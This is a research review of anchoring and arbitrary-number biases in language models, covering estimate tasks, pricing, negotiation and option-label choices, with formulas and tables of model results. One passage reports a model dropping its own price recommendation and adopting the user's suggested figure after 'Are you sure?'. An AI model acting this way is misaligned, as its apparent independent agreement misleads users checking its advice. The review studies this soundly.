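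The method can't be used on many commercial models because they don't reveal the probabilities it needs. Rescaling also hides how likely the candidates were originally. If a model would nearly always begin its reply with "I would guess", the expected value may describe a tiny fraction of what it would write. And the 101 probabilities come from the same two prompts, so they are not independent observations. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore treats its significance tests as diagnostics for those prompts, not as evidence about other prompts.

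The same study also computes a single sensitivity score from several measures, including the shift in expected value, significance levels and an estimate of how much the anchor contributes to the probabilities. The score was negative for GPT-Neo-125M, a small model, even though the model's expected values mostly moved in the same direction as the anchors. The individual measures are easier to interpret than the combined score.

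Owusu and colleagues compute expected values from multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options. They average the probabilities over 20 random orders of the options, so that a preference for a letter or position largely cancels out, and then divide the shift in expected value by the range of the options. With nine options, 66 percent of questions showed both a downward shift after the low anchor and an upward shift after the high one in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. With two options, only 2 percent did, and the high anchor lowered the expected value on average. An anchoring measure built for estimates may therefore fail when the model has only two answers to choose from.

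An expected value can also stay the same while the probabilities change. In the three-answer example, a number that changed them from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would leave the expected value at 30. Owusu and colleagues therefore also report the total variation distance:

Total variation distance = ½ × sum over all candidates of |probability with anchor − probability without anchor|

The distance between the two distributions ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap, and is 0.4 here. It measures how much probability moved, but not whether it moved toward the anchor.

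To compare the model's support for the correct option and the anchor option, Owusu and colleagues use the logit, the raw score that a model gives each possible token before turning the scores into probabilities:

Logit difference = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

The measure is the value for the prompt with a number minus the value for the prompt without one. A result of −1 means that the odds of the anchor option against the correct one have grown by a factor of about 2.7. The measure does not capture probability that moves to options between those two. Its correlation with the shift in expected value ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 across models and anchors, so it is a reasonable substitute for that shift only in some cases.

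### Choices between identical options

None of these formulas applies to a choice between two identical kettles. Instead, a researcher can measure how often the model picks the kettle with the higher number when that kettle comes first, and how often when it comes second.

Suppose the higher-numbered kettle wins 78 of 100 trials when it comes first and 58 of 100 when it comes second. Call these shares F and S:

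Number effect = (F + S) / 2 − 0.5

Position effect = (F − S) / 2

The average of 0.78 and 0.58 is 0.68, so the number effect is 18 percentage points above chance. Half the difference between them is 0.10, so the position effect is 10 points in favour of the first option. Counting wins by position gives the same position effect. The first kettle wins 78 trials in one layout and 42 in the other, an average of 60, which is 10 above chance.

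Some studies might report the same data as a number effect of 36 points, because swapping the numbers raises a kettle's chance of winning from 32 to 68 percent. Both figures are correct, but readers comparing studies need to know which one each study uses. If the prompt allows "no preference", the number effect is half the difference between the share of trials won by the higher number and the share won by the lower, averaged over the two layouts. When no answer is "no preference", this gives the same result as the formula above.

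The two layouts, with the higher-numbered kettle first or second, need equal weight. If 150 trials put that kettle first and only 50 put it second, pooling all 200 would give the higher-numbered kettle 73 percent of the wins, and part of the position effect would look like an effect of the number. If the first kettle is always labeled "A", the position effect also includes any preference for that label.

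A strong position effect can also hide a number effect. Suppose the higher-numbered kettle wins 99 percent of trials when first and 5 percent when second. The number effect is only 2 points, because shares this close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further. Converting each share p to log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], before averaging reduces this problem. The average is then 0.83, slightly more than the 0.79 for the original shares of 78 and 58 percent, so on this scale the number matters about as much in both cases. But if a model always picks the first option, the log-odds are infinite, and the number's effect can't be measured from the model's choices.

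### How the measures can mislead

Small errors in the answers become large errors in the index when the anchors are close together. If each median is uncertain by about 10 seats, the index is uncertain by about 0.04 when the anchors are 400 apart and by about 0.7 when they are 20 apart. Rounding makes this worse. If the anchors are 200 and 210, a model that answers in multiples of 50 can only have an index that is a multiple of 5.

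The index is the gap between the groups' answers divided by the gap between their anchors. Yasseri and Reher found that the gap between answers grew more and more slowly as the anchors moved further apart, so the index falls when the anchors are extreme, even if the answers are still moving. The index can also understate the pull of anchors that lie on the same side of the baseline. If a model's unanchored estimate is 2,000, anchors of 200 and 450 might both lower it to 1,500. The index would be 0, although each anchor moved the answer by 500.

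Scales with fixed ends limit how far some answers can move. A model that allocates 100 percent of a budget without an anchor cannot allocate more after a high one, so a score of zero does not show that it resisted the anchor. When the reference value is zero, the formula of Malberg and colleagues exaggerates small moves, giving a move from 0 to 10 percent the maximum score of 1, the same as a move from 0 to 100. Their scale also has only 11 steps, so a pull of 3 or 4 points may not register.

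Averages over questions can hide shifts in opposite directions. If a model has an index of 0.4 on half the questions and −0.4 on the other half, the average is 0. Huang and colleagues found some negative indices and took the absolute value of each index before averaging. This would turn the 0 into 0.4, which counts movement away from the anchors as anchoring and also makes random noise look like an effect. They also capped each index at 1. It is safest to keep the signs and show the results for individual questions. The same applies to choices, where a preference for high numbers on kettles could cancel a preference for low numbers on something else.

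Asking a model the same question 100 times at temperature zero yields roughly one observation. If the answers after the high and low anchors differ at all, the difference will look overwhelming in a significance test that treats the repeats as independent, because the repeats don't vary. The anchor may also have changed the model's probabilities without changing its answer. Malberg and colleagues run their models at temperature zero, but they get variation from 200 management scenarios with five test cases each, so their averages describe how a model behaves across many situations.

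Indices from different sets of questions are hard to compare. The players in Yasseri and Reher's experiment had an average index of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the participants in Jacowitz and Kahneman's. The players weren't necessarily more suggestible, because their hints were mostly true figures about the thing they were predicting, such as the longest recent duration of the same flight, and it made sense to use them. Huang and colleagues compare models with a human range of 0.4 to 0.6 from studies that used other questions. A model might score below that range because it resists anchors, or because it already knows more of the answers. To tell which, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions with the same anchors, and check how much each knew beforehand.

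## Do irrelevant numbers shift models' estimates and prices?

An unrelated number can greatly shift the estimates of small language models, and it usually shifts those of larger models less. A model's knowledge of the question seems to matter even more than its size. The evidence on prices is more limited because much of it comes from suggested prices and opponents' offers, which a sensible adviser or bargainer would consider.

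Two studies from 2024 did not isolate the effect of irrelevant numbers. Malberg and colleagues used a percentage put to a manager as the anchor, which looks like a hint. Lou and Sun found that answers moved in the direction of the anchor in 151 of 162 comparisons, but many of their anchors were facts or opinions.

### The SynAnchors questions

Huang and colleagues built a data set called SynAnchors. In 60 of its questions, the model must first compare the answer with a number, and another 40 follow an unrelated sentence that contains a number. Annotators wrote a few seed questions, and DeepSeek-R1 generated more in the same style. The annotators then removed questions that models had probably memorised, and they looked up the true answers. For example, they preferred a question about how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter to one about its height, because the height appears in many texts.

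One of the comparison questions asks how many billion cubic metres of water the world's avocado farms use each year (the accepted answer is 6.9). The model says whether the figure is higher or lower than 3.65, then gives its own estimate. In a separate conversation, it gets the same question with 10.85 instead. One of the other questions first states that the number of socks in your drawer is 939, then asks how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest (about 390).

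Huang and colleagues asked most of the models each version of a question 100 times and discarded the highest and lowest 15 percent of the answers. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors led to significantly different answers and the anchoring index was above 0.4. They counted a question with an unrelated sentence as anchored if the sentence made a significant difference to the answers and the relative error was above 0.2.

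| Model | Comparison: anchoring index | Comparison: questions anchored | Unrelated sentence: relative error | Unrelated sentence: questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% |
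| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% |

The two reasoning models and GPT-4o have the lowest indices. The figures for four small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Falcon3-7B, are less reliable because at least 10 percent of each model's results on comparison questions were unusable.

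For eight of the eleven models, an unrelated sentence anchored a smaller share of questions than a comparison did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker link between the number and the question. However, the two shares are based on different thresholds. A comparison question needs an index above 0.4, which corresponds to a weight of more than 40 percent on the anchor. A question after an unrelated sentence needs a relative error of only 0.2, which can be very easy to reach. Suppose a model would say without an anchor that the Eiffel Tower shrinks by 15 centimetres, which is the accepted answer, and the sentence before the question says you have 514 notifications on your phone. An answer of 18 centimetres would reach the threshold after moving only 0.6 percent of the way to 514. For the Amazon trees, the answer would have to move 14 percent of the way from 390 to 939.

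The unequal thresholds therefore strengthen the finding, at least for questions like these, because unrelated sentences had the easier threshold and still met it less often in most models. In Qwen3-235B, they met it on 2 of 40 questions.

In the two smallest models, however, unrelated sentences changed the answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. People seem to differ, since the three experiments by Shanks and colleagues suggest that a merely nearby number probably doesn't affect people's price estimates. But relative error ignores direction, so some of the models' answers may have moved away from the anchor. Any extra sentence might also change the answers of models this small, even if it contained no number, so a sentence about socks without a number would have been a useful control.

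### Are models anchored more than people?

Huang and colleagues put the human anchoring index at about 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most of the models are anchored at least as strongly as people. Their figures only weakly support this, since four models fall within the human range, two are slightly above it and five are below.

The comparison is also unfair, first because the two studies chose their anchors differently. Jacowitz and Kahneman's were as far apart as 70 and 2,000 miles for the length of the Mississippi. Huang and colleagues set theirs between half and twice the true value, and the high anchor for the avocado question is only three times the low one. If an anchor's effect levels off with distance, as Yasseri and Reher found in people, anchors that are closer together produce a higher index even when susceptibility is the same.

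Anchors that are close together also magnify random variation in the index. Suppose the anchors have no effect on a model's answers to the avocado question, which are normally distributed around 60 billion cubic metres with a standard deviation of 20 billion. With 100 answers per anchor, the two medians would still differ by about 2.8 billion on average. Because the anchors are 7.2 billion apart and Huang and colleagues ignore the sign of the index, the model's expected index would be nearly 0.4, the bottom of the human range. The share of questions counted as anchored is a safer measure because a question counts only if the difference is also significant.

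The comparison step could itself shift estimates if a model favours one of the two answers. The prompt tells the model to reply with only "Higher" or "Lower", in that order. A model might estimate 7 billion cubic metres without an anchor but tend to reply "Higher" to any such question. After the low anchor of 3.65, it can reply "Higher" and then estimate 7 without contradicting itself. If it replies "Higher" to the high anchor of 10.85, it has to estimate at least 10.85 to stay consistent. The index would then be at least (10.85 − 7) / (10.85 − 3.65), or 0.53, because the model favours one word. People's first answers are biased too, but not necessarily for this reason. Huang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they traced the computation inside Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the model's own first answer had little influence on its estimate, though this analysis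 covered only six comparison questions in one model. Swapping the order of the two words in half the trials would test the explanation more directly.

The prompt also forbids refusals. A model that would otherwise have answered that it didn't know how much water avocados need must produce a figure, and the only figure in the conversation is the anchor. Using it is reasonable, because every anchor in the comparison questions lies between half and twice the true value, so a model that simply repeated it would never be wrong by more than a factor of two. The prompt doesn't state this range, but a model could reasonably infer that the number is sensible. These anchors are better described as unexplained hints than as irrelevant numbers, and a high index on them is compatible with good judgment.

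Close anchors and unsigned indices probably raise the models' scores relative to people's, while any facts the models know that the human participants didn't would lower them. The table is therefore more useful for comparing models with one another than for ranking them against people.

### What the model already knows

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the effect of knowledge directly by asking gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, anchoring questions about ordinary general-knowledge quantities and matched questions about invented commodities. The typical anchoring index was exactly zero for the real quantities and close to 1 for the invented ones. The same model can therefore look immune to anchors or completely dependent on them, and the difference between these two results is larger than that between any two models in the table above.

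An average index can hide differences between questions. A model with an index of 0.5 might move halfway toward every anchor, or it might ignore the anchor on half the questions and copy it on the rest. Better information about the questions where it copied the anchor would help the second model, but a general resistance to numbers would help it little.

Language models have read many descriptions of anchoring studies, so a model that recognises the set-up might give the answer it associates with a human participant. Bose tested for this by telling the model in half the trials that this was a study of anchoring bias, and presenting the task as a routine estimate in the other half. The label made no real difference, so anchoring in gpt-oss-120B doesn't seem to depend on being told what the experiment is about. In a test of conformity, by contrast, the same model never went along with a group's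 wrong answer when the experiment wasn't named, but did so in 83 percent of trials when it was.

Copying the anchor for an invented commodity may be perfectly reasonable, as Bose points out, because it is the only information available. Basic statistics explains why. Suppose a model's own guess and a hint are both uncertain, with errors that are independent and normally distributed. The best estimate is a weighted average, and the weight on the hint is:

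Weight on the hint = variance of own guess / (variance of own guess + variance of hint)

If the hint is typically off by 200 units and the model's own guess by 1,000, the hint should get 1,000,000 / 1,040,000, or 96 percent, of the weight. If the model's own guess is typically off by only 20, the hint should get 400 / 40,400, or 1 percent. A perfectly rational estimator would therefore show roughly the pattern Bose found.

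This defence works only if the number is a hint. A number from an unrelated random generator provides no information about the quantity, so a model should give it no weight, however little the model knows. Jhang tested this with the numbers declared to be random, asking models whether the true value was higher or lower than the number and then asking for an estimate. The main test had 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors.

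Qwen3-8B, a small model running without its reasoning mode, had a logarithmic anchoring index of about 0.95. Its answers after the high number were typically about 2.15 times its answers after the low one, and the high number was 2.25 times the low one. So the model almost repeated a number that the prompt had described as random and unrelated. Jhang ran no confirmatory test on Qwen3-8B, so this result is only descriptive, but the effect is large and hard to defend as a reasonable use of evidence. In the Amsterdam experiment, by contrast, people who had rolled a die to produce a price largely ignored it.

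By contrast, the larger models gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had small average indices. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which means its answers were about 3 percent higher after the high number than after the low one. This is consistent with Bose's result of zero for the same model on familiar quantities. The planned tests found no significant effect of the random number for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, although this doesn't establish that the effect is zero.

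Jhang had to drop those tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because a screening round showed that these models already knew too many of the answers. The SynAnchors annotators had picked questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, so unfamiliar questions evidently don't stay unfamiliar for long. A low index on an old set of questions may now reflect a model's knowledge more than its resistance to anchors.

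Bose's and Jhang's results don't show how a model would price an invented commodity after seeing a number declared to be random. The model couldn't know the price, and the number wouldn't help. If gpt-oss-120b copied the number anyway, it would have the same problem as Qwen3-8B, and its knowledge of ordinary facts would have hidden it. If it ignored the number, its near-total reliance on anchors in Bose's test would look like a sensible response to a hint. Susceptibility may also depend somewhat more on confidence than on knowledge. In earlier experiments by Owusu and Feldman (2026), which Owusu and colleagues cite, models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were right.

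Other studies suggest that generalising from any single form of the test is risky. AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across what Jhang calls "prompt pathways". Bose also describes a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models. Anchoring on factual quantities was weak there too, and for most of the biases, differences in prompt wording created more uncertainty than random variation between trials.

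### Recommended prices

Questions about prices often have no true answer to look up, unlike a question about how many trees are in the Amazon. SynAnchors includes a few price questions, one of which asks what the model would realistically pay for a cinema ticket after comparing the price with either $12.13 or $21.22. Huang and colleagues use $15.50 as the accepted value, but an answer of $18 isn't a factual mistake. Both anchors are also plausible ticket prices, so some movement toward them is understandable.

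*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* compared several models in a pricing scenario, running each model 20 times in each of two anchoring conditions. GPT-4o's anchoring index was 13.12 percent and GPT-4.5's was 5.67 percent. By the usual formula, anchors $100 apart would produce prices about $13 apart for GPT-4o and a little under $6 apart for GPT-4.5. Both indices are well below the 0.340 (34 percent) that GPT-4o scored on the comparison questions in SynAnchors, but the tasks are too different to conclude that prices are harder to anchor.

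The other models gave the same price in every run, whatever the anchor. The study's conclusion that anchoring depends on the model holds for these results, but 20 identical answers carry little more information than one and could hide a small shift. A model that sets a price by adding a fixed margin to a stated cost might never use the anchor in this scenario, but still be affected by one when no cost is given.

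Whether GPT-4o's shift was a mistake depends on what the anchor represented. If a rival shop charges $120 for the kettle instead of $20, a retailer should probably charge more, and an index of 0.13 might be too low. The same index would indicate a small error if the anchor were a random number.

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) examines suggested prices, which can be informative. A shop owner who asks what to charge for a kettle and mentions $90 may know her customers, so the model has some reason to take the figure seriously. The study found that a model can recommend a different price and then abandon it when the user asks "Are you sure?". After this one question, Claude often adopted the suggested price, even when it was implausible, while ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously.

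The model can infer from "Are you sure?" that the user has doubts, although the question contains no number and no information about the kettle. The obvious way to satisfy her is to go back to the price she suggested. Claude may therefore have reversed its answer out of deference to her, with the $90 determining only the new price. Anchoring would be the better explanation if a $90 price for an unrelated product had the same effect after the same question. Researchers could also ask "Are you sure?" when nobody has suggested a price, to see how often the model changes its recommendation anyway.

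The practical problem is the same under either explanation. A manager who asks "Are you sure?" is usually trying to check the advice. If the model then recommends the manager's own figure, it appears to agree independently. Its reasons may sound convincing both before and after the change, so someone who reads only the final answer can't tell that the model first recommended a different price.

### Offers in a negotiation

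In a negotiation, the number is an opponent's offer, which affects the bargaining whether or not it changes anyone's view of what the item is worth. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain over prices and instructed the seller models to use the anchoring effect. They assessed the negotiations with one objective and one subjective measure, and concluded that anchoring influences models the way it influences people.

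A seller's higher opening offer can raise the final price even if the buyer is unbiased. If a buyer opens at $40 for a kettle and the two sides always meet in the middle, they settle on $60 when the seller opens at $80 and on $70 when the seller opens at $100. Raising the offer by $20 raises the price by $10, which gives an anchoring index of 0.5. But the buyer may have believed all along that the kettle was worth $75, which is more than either price.

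The opening offer can also be evidence. A seller who asks for $100 may have paid more for the kettle or may have another buyer waiting. A buyer who raises a bid for this reason is making an inference, which may be wrong if the seller is bluffing. Allowing for bluffs is part of bargaining well, but it is a different skill from ignoring a random number.

The instruction to the sellers also makes the effect of the opening price hard to isolate. A model told to use anchoring might open with a higher price, argue harder for it, or make smaller concessions afterwards, and any of these could raise the final price. An experimenter could instead script the seller so that only the opening offer differs between two negotiations, and ask the buyer privately before and after the offer what the kettle is worth. If the buyer pays more but its private valuation stays the same, the offer has worked as a bargaining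 move. If the valuation rises as well, the buyer has either learned something from the offer or been anchored by it. A third condition, in which the buyer knows that a random generator set the opening price, would help distinguish learning from anchoring.

### Could random digits change what a model would pay?

Ariely and colleagues tested whether students' social security digits changed what they would pay for products such as a bottle of wine. Experiments with suggested prices or opponents' offers can't answer that question for language models. A model has no social security number, so an experimenter would have to supply two random digits and say where they came from. The model would then state whether it would buy each product at the price those digits give, and name the most it would pay. Repeating this with many digits and several products would show whether the model's prices rise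 with the digits while the products stay in the same order by price, as they did for the students.

If Bose's results for estimates carry over to valuations, random digits should hardly change what a model would pay for a popular keyboard with a well-known retail price. They might greatly change its price for an invented product, and since the digits would be recognizably random, this time it would be unreasonable to treat them as a hint. Unlike the students in the original experiment, the model would not have to pay for what it bought. A shopping agent with a fixed budget and a list of things to buy would be closer to the students' situation, since overpaying for the wine would leave less for everything else.

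## Do models choose between identical options by the number attached?

A limited search found no experiment that gave a model two identical descriptions with different meaningless numbers, although one may exist. The indirect evidence comes from models choosing between bare numbers, from multiple-choice tests with different option labels, and from surveys of models' preferences. It makes it plausible that the attached number would affect a choice between identical options, but doesn't establish that it does.

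The closest design is a code review experiment in *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, where a model reads a piece of Python code and decides whether to merge it or test it first. Only a tag naming a coding agent changes, so any change in the probability of merging is an effect of the tag. In the main version, testing takes 3 minutes and merging a bug loses 2 hours. To lose as little time as possible, a reviewer should merge only if the chance of a bug is below 3 in 120, or 2.5 percent, so a slight change in trust can reverse the decision.

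However, an agent's name may be real evidence about the code, since some agents presumably write more bugs than others. The model also judges one piece of code at a time. The missing test would have the model choose between two copies of the same code, tagged "Submission 112" and "Submission 907".

### Choosing between bare numbers

Blumer and colleagues tested five models, which mostly preferred the larger of two numbers. They arranged 200 numbers in a random cycle and paired each number with its two neighbors, which gave 200 pairs. They showed each model the two numbers side by side, separated by a vertical bar, and asked it to reply with only the number it chose. The options had no labels, such as "A" or "1", that could affect the choice. The table shows the results for each model.

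| Model | Larger number wins | First number wins | Multiple of ten beats another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 59% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 63% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 76% | 48% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 72% | 57% | 48% |

The number effect is therefore 20 to 29 points above chance. For most of these models it is much larger than the position effect, which is 13 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Gemini 3 Flash. The two effects add up in individual comparisons. Haiku's figures imply that it chose the option with the larger number about 92 percent of the time when that option came first and about 66 percent when it came second.

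A single model's position effect also varies with the kind of option. Haiku chose the first of two personal names 82 percent of the time, but the first of two fictional cities 51 percent of the time. GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two names about half the time and the first of two cities 39 percent of the time. An experimenter testing the kettles therefore can't use a position correction measured on a different kind of option.

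A model's choices could also be lopsided for reasons unrelated to size. If it ranked the numbers by some other quality, the larger number could by chance win more or less than half of the pairs. Blumer and colleagues checked this by ranking the numbers at random and picking the higher-ranked number in every pair. In three such rankings, the larger number won 48, 55 and 41 percent of the time. The models chose the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time, which is well outside this range, so chance is a poor explanation.

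The 41 percent result still shows the risk of testing the kettles with only a few item codes. Even with 200 pairs, a ranking unrelated to the size of the codes produced an apparent number effect of minus 9 points. Asking about items 112 and 907 a thousand times would give a precise figure for those two codes, but little evidence about whether a model chooses higher codes more often in general. Testing many different pairs is therefore more important than repeating one pair many times.

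Larger numbers also tend to have more digits and a higher digit sum, but neither seems to explain the result. Only 14 percent of the pairs differed in order of magnitude. In those pairs, models chose the larger number 58 to 75 percent of the time, and each model's rate was below its overall rate. Models may favor some short numbers, such as 7, but 28 pairs are too few to say. Models chose the number with the higher digit sum 57 to 64 percent of the time. This pattern is weaker than the one for size, so the preference for larger numbers probably explains it, rather than the reverse.

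### How much the wording matters

A model produced the 50 wordings by paraphrasing a single question, and they were supposed to mean the same thing. But differences between wordings accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in Haiku's results and 10 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. In Gemini 3 Flash they accounted for less than 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from noise. Wording also matters when a model can name any number. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Qwen3-4B's choice changed from 17 to 15 under a different wording.

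Some of the wordings almost call for the larger number. One asks which number has "a greater intrinsic value", and 907 is a sensible answer. Five of the 50 questions contain the word "higher" or "greater", but they can't account for the whole result. Even if the larger number had won every comparison under those five, it would still have had to win 67 to 77 percent of the comparisons under the other 45 to produce the overall figures.

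The most unusual wording asked which of the two the model would "put first". With names and cities, Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet. With numbers, according to the paper's text, it chose the one that comes first on a number line, which would be the smaller one. But the caption of the corresponding figure describes the larger number as the one "sorted first", so the direction is uncertain. Either way, the wording had turned a question about preference into one about sorting. If a shopper asks an assistant which of two kettles to put first on a list, the assistant might likewise sort them by item code if the codes are prominent.

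Blumer and colleagues also measured how consistent the choices were, using an older set of comparisons that paired every number with every other. If a model is perfectly consistent, the numbers can be ranked so that it always chooses the higher-ranked one. They looked for the ranking that the fewest results contradicted. After a majority vote across the 50 wordings, 17 percent of the results for numbers contradicted the best ranking they found, compared with 9 percent for cities and 7 percent for names. So the models do have preferences among numbers, but these are less consistent than their preferences among names.

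The contradiction rate varied far more between individual wordings. Asking which number to put first led to contradictions in only 0.2 percent of cases, while asking which number the model would "personally fancy" led to them in a third, still fewer than random guessing would produce. Part of this inconsistency comes from position, because a model that picks the first option in both orders contradicts itself.

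### The puzzle of the multiples of ten

Blumer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out which features of a number cause it to win, giving each feature its own effect on the odds. They then tested the model on new minimal pairs, which varied one feature and kept the others as constant as possible. The predictions for numbers were off by an average of 5 percentage points and had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual win rates, which is reassuring for the set of features as a whole.

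The results for multiples of ten conflict. In the table above, they win between 37 and 52 percent of the time, so models seem either indifferent to them or biased against them. In the minimal pairs, they win 81 to 85 percent of the time, which is 31 to 35 points above 50 percent. The paper presents this as a preference that stays strong whichever method is used, and doesn't explain the conflict with its own table.

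Part of the answer may be that no minimal pair can isolate this feature. A multiple of ten is divisible by both 2 and 5, so any number that isn't a multiple of ten must lack at least one of those properties. For example, if 340 is paired with 342, only 340 is divisible by 5, and if it is paired with 345, only 340 is even. The 31 to 35 points therefore measure a combination of features that varies with the numbers being paired.

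The 83 percent win rate is not believable if the round number's opponents were other even numbers, like 342. Such numbers make up four ninths of all possible opponents, if last digits are evenly spread, so those wins alone would give the round number 37 percent of all its comparisons. That is already its total for Haiku and GPT-5 Mini, so it would have to lose every comparison with an odd number, even when it was the larger of the two. If the opponents were numbers like 345, which are only one ninth of the total, the round number would need to win about 31 percent of its other comparisons, which is at least possible.

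The figures in the table are also uncertain. Only 22 percent of the pairs, or about 44, set a multiple of ten against another number, and one of the random rankings gave multiples of ten a win rate of 61 percent. In a sample of this size, a true rate of 50 percent could easily produce an observed rate of 37 percent. However, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports avoidance of round numbers, which fits the table better than it fits the minimal pairs.

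The paper doesn't establish whether models like or dislike round numbers. The preference for larger numbers is much better supported, because it appears in all five models and is based on far more pairs. It is still an association; the paper's description of the minimal-pair check gives no separate figure for size, and size can't change without some of the digits changing too. A test with the kettles should either leave out round item codes or give them equally often to both kettles.

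Even a firm preference between bare numbers might not carry over to item codes, because a prompt about kettles doesn't draw attention to the code the way a question about numbers draws attention to the numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* suggests that a model's habits in choosing numbers may affect any task in which it picks arbitrarily between equivalent options, but notes that nobody has yet tested this in its setting with non-numeric options.

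### Numbers as option labels

Option labels are closer to item codes, because a label is attached to an option but doesn't describe it. Most research on them uses letters and questions that have right answers. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models that are now several generations old. On a thousand questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, Llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. On the full test, moving every right answer to A raised its score from 53.1 to 68.2 percent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2 percent.

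These figures don't show whether the model favoured the letter A or the top of the list. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two by shuffling the letters, so that the labels might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured certain positions, its success rate should then have been about the same for every letter, because each letter would have appeared in both good and bad positions. But the standard deviation of the success rates across letters barely changed, from 5.5 points to 5.1. When the researchers removed the letters and asked the model to write out its chosen answer, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the label and less from the position.

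Labelling the options 1, 2, 3 and 4 didn't remove the problem. The standard deviation for the same test was 3.8, which Zheng and colleagues don't regard as a notable improvement on the letters. This figure shows how uneven the success rates are, but not whether GPT-3.5-turbo favoured, say, 1 over 4.

Removing the labels also changes the task, since the model has to write out an answer instead of naming a letter, so any change in bias may not come from the labels alone. Removing them was effective at reducing bias in GPT-3.5-turbo, but Llama-30B kept a substantial bias without labels, and in some Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on two of the three tests. *Hearing the Order* (2025) repeated the comparison with models that answer questions about audio recordings. Labels generally made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on bias. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, removing them reduced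 the bias on one test and increased it on the other.

More recent work with text models suggests that an option's position matters more than its label. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the four answer options from an examination for Ukrainian judges but hid the questions. He labeled the options with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option about equally under all three, choosing it in 9.2, 9.8 and 9.0 percent of cases respectively. If the model had been avoiding the letter A itself, replacing it with the digit 1 should have changed that rate. Ovcharov concludes that the bias on these questions is "positional first and token-dependent second".

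The labels did matter for the last option. Sonnet chose it 41.5 percent of the time when it was labeled D, 47.7 percent when the label was a Cyrillic letter and 31.0 percent when it was 4. With 400 questions, the drop of 10.5 points from D to 4 is unlikely to be chance. The labels always ran in their usual order, with 1 at the top and 4 at the bottom. A model could have learned to avoid the first symbol in a series, and in this design that would look the same as avoiding the first position.

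Ovcharov separated the effect of position from that of content by moving the right answer through all four places and adding up the success rates. If a model ignores the content of the options, its success rate with the answer in a given place is just how often it picks that place, so the four rates must add up to 100 percent. Sonnet's rates added up to 143 percent, so it was using the content despite its strong preference for the last place. GPT-5.6 picked the four places almost equally often, and its rates added up to 201 percent.

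The same method would work with four identical kettles. The experimenter would move the tag "Item 907" through the four positions, keeping the other three tags in the same order, and add up the percentage of trials at each position in which the model picks the kettle with that tag. If the number has no effect, the total should be 100 percent, however much the model favours one position. A total of 140 percent would mean that the model picks that kettle in 35 percent of trials on average instead of 25.

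In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that answer questions about images. Changing the options' labels while keeping their order fixed changed 9 percent of the answers on average, and reordering the options changed 15 percent. The labels stayed in place during reordering, so an option that moved from the top to the bottom also went from A to D. The 15 percent therefore combines the effects of position and label.

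One of these models, JEV-27B-VL, changed about 2 percent of its answers when digits replaced the letters and 14 percent when the letters ran backwards, so the unexpected order affected it much more than the digits did. This casts some doubt on experiments that shuffle labels to isolate the effect of each symbol, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, because an odd sequence such as B, D, A, C may itself disrupt a model's answers. When they shuffled GPT-3.5-turbo's labels, its accuracy fell from 67.2 to 63.9 percent.

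Measuring only accuracy can miss effects of this kind. In the study by Li and colleagues, reordering the options changed 24 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's answers but reduced its accuracy by only 0.2 points, because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A choice between identical kettles has no right answer, so an effect could be detected only from the choices themselves.

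The studies therefore disagree about whether label or position dominates, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the direction of option bias as disputed. It cites work that found a preference for "A" across 43 models even when the options were in random order. If only the contents were shuffled, that preference could still come from either label or position, because A was always at the top of the list. Much of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between models and from methods that test different things. Removing labels, changing the alphabet, reversing the letters and moving the options are separate interventions and need not give the same result.

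### Why similar options are the hard case

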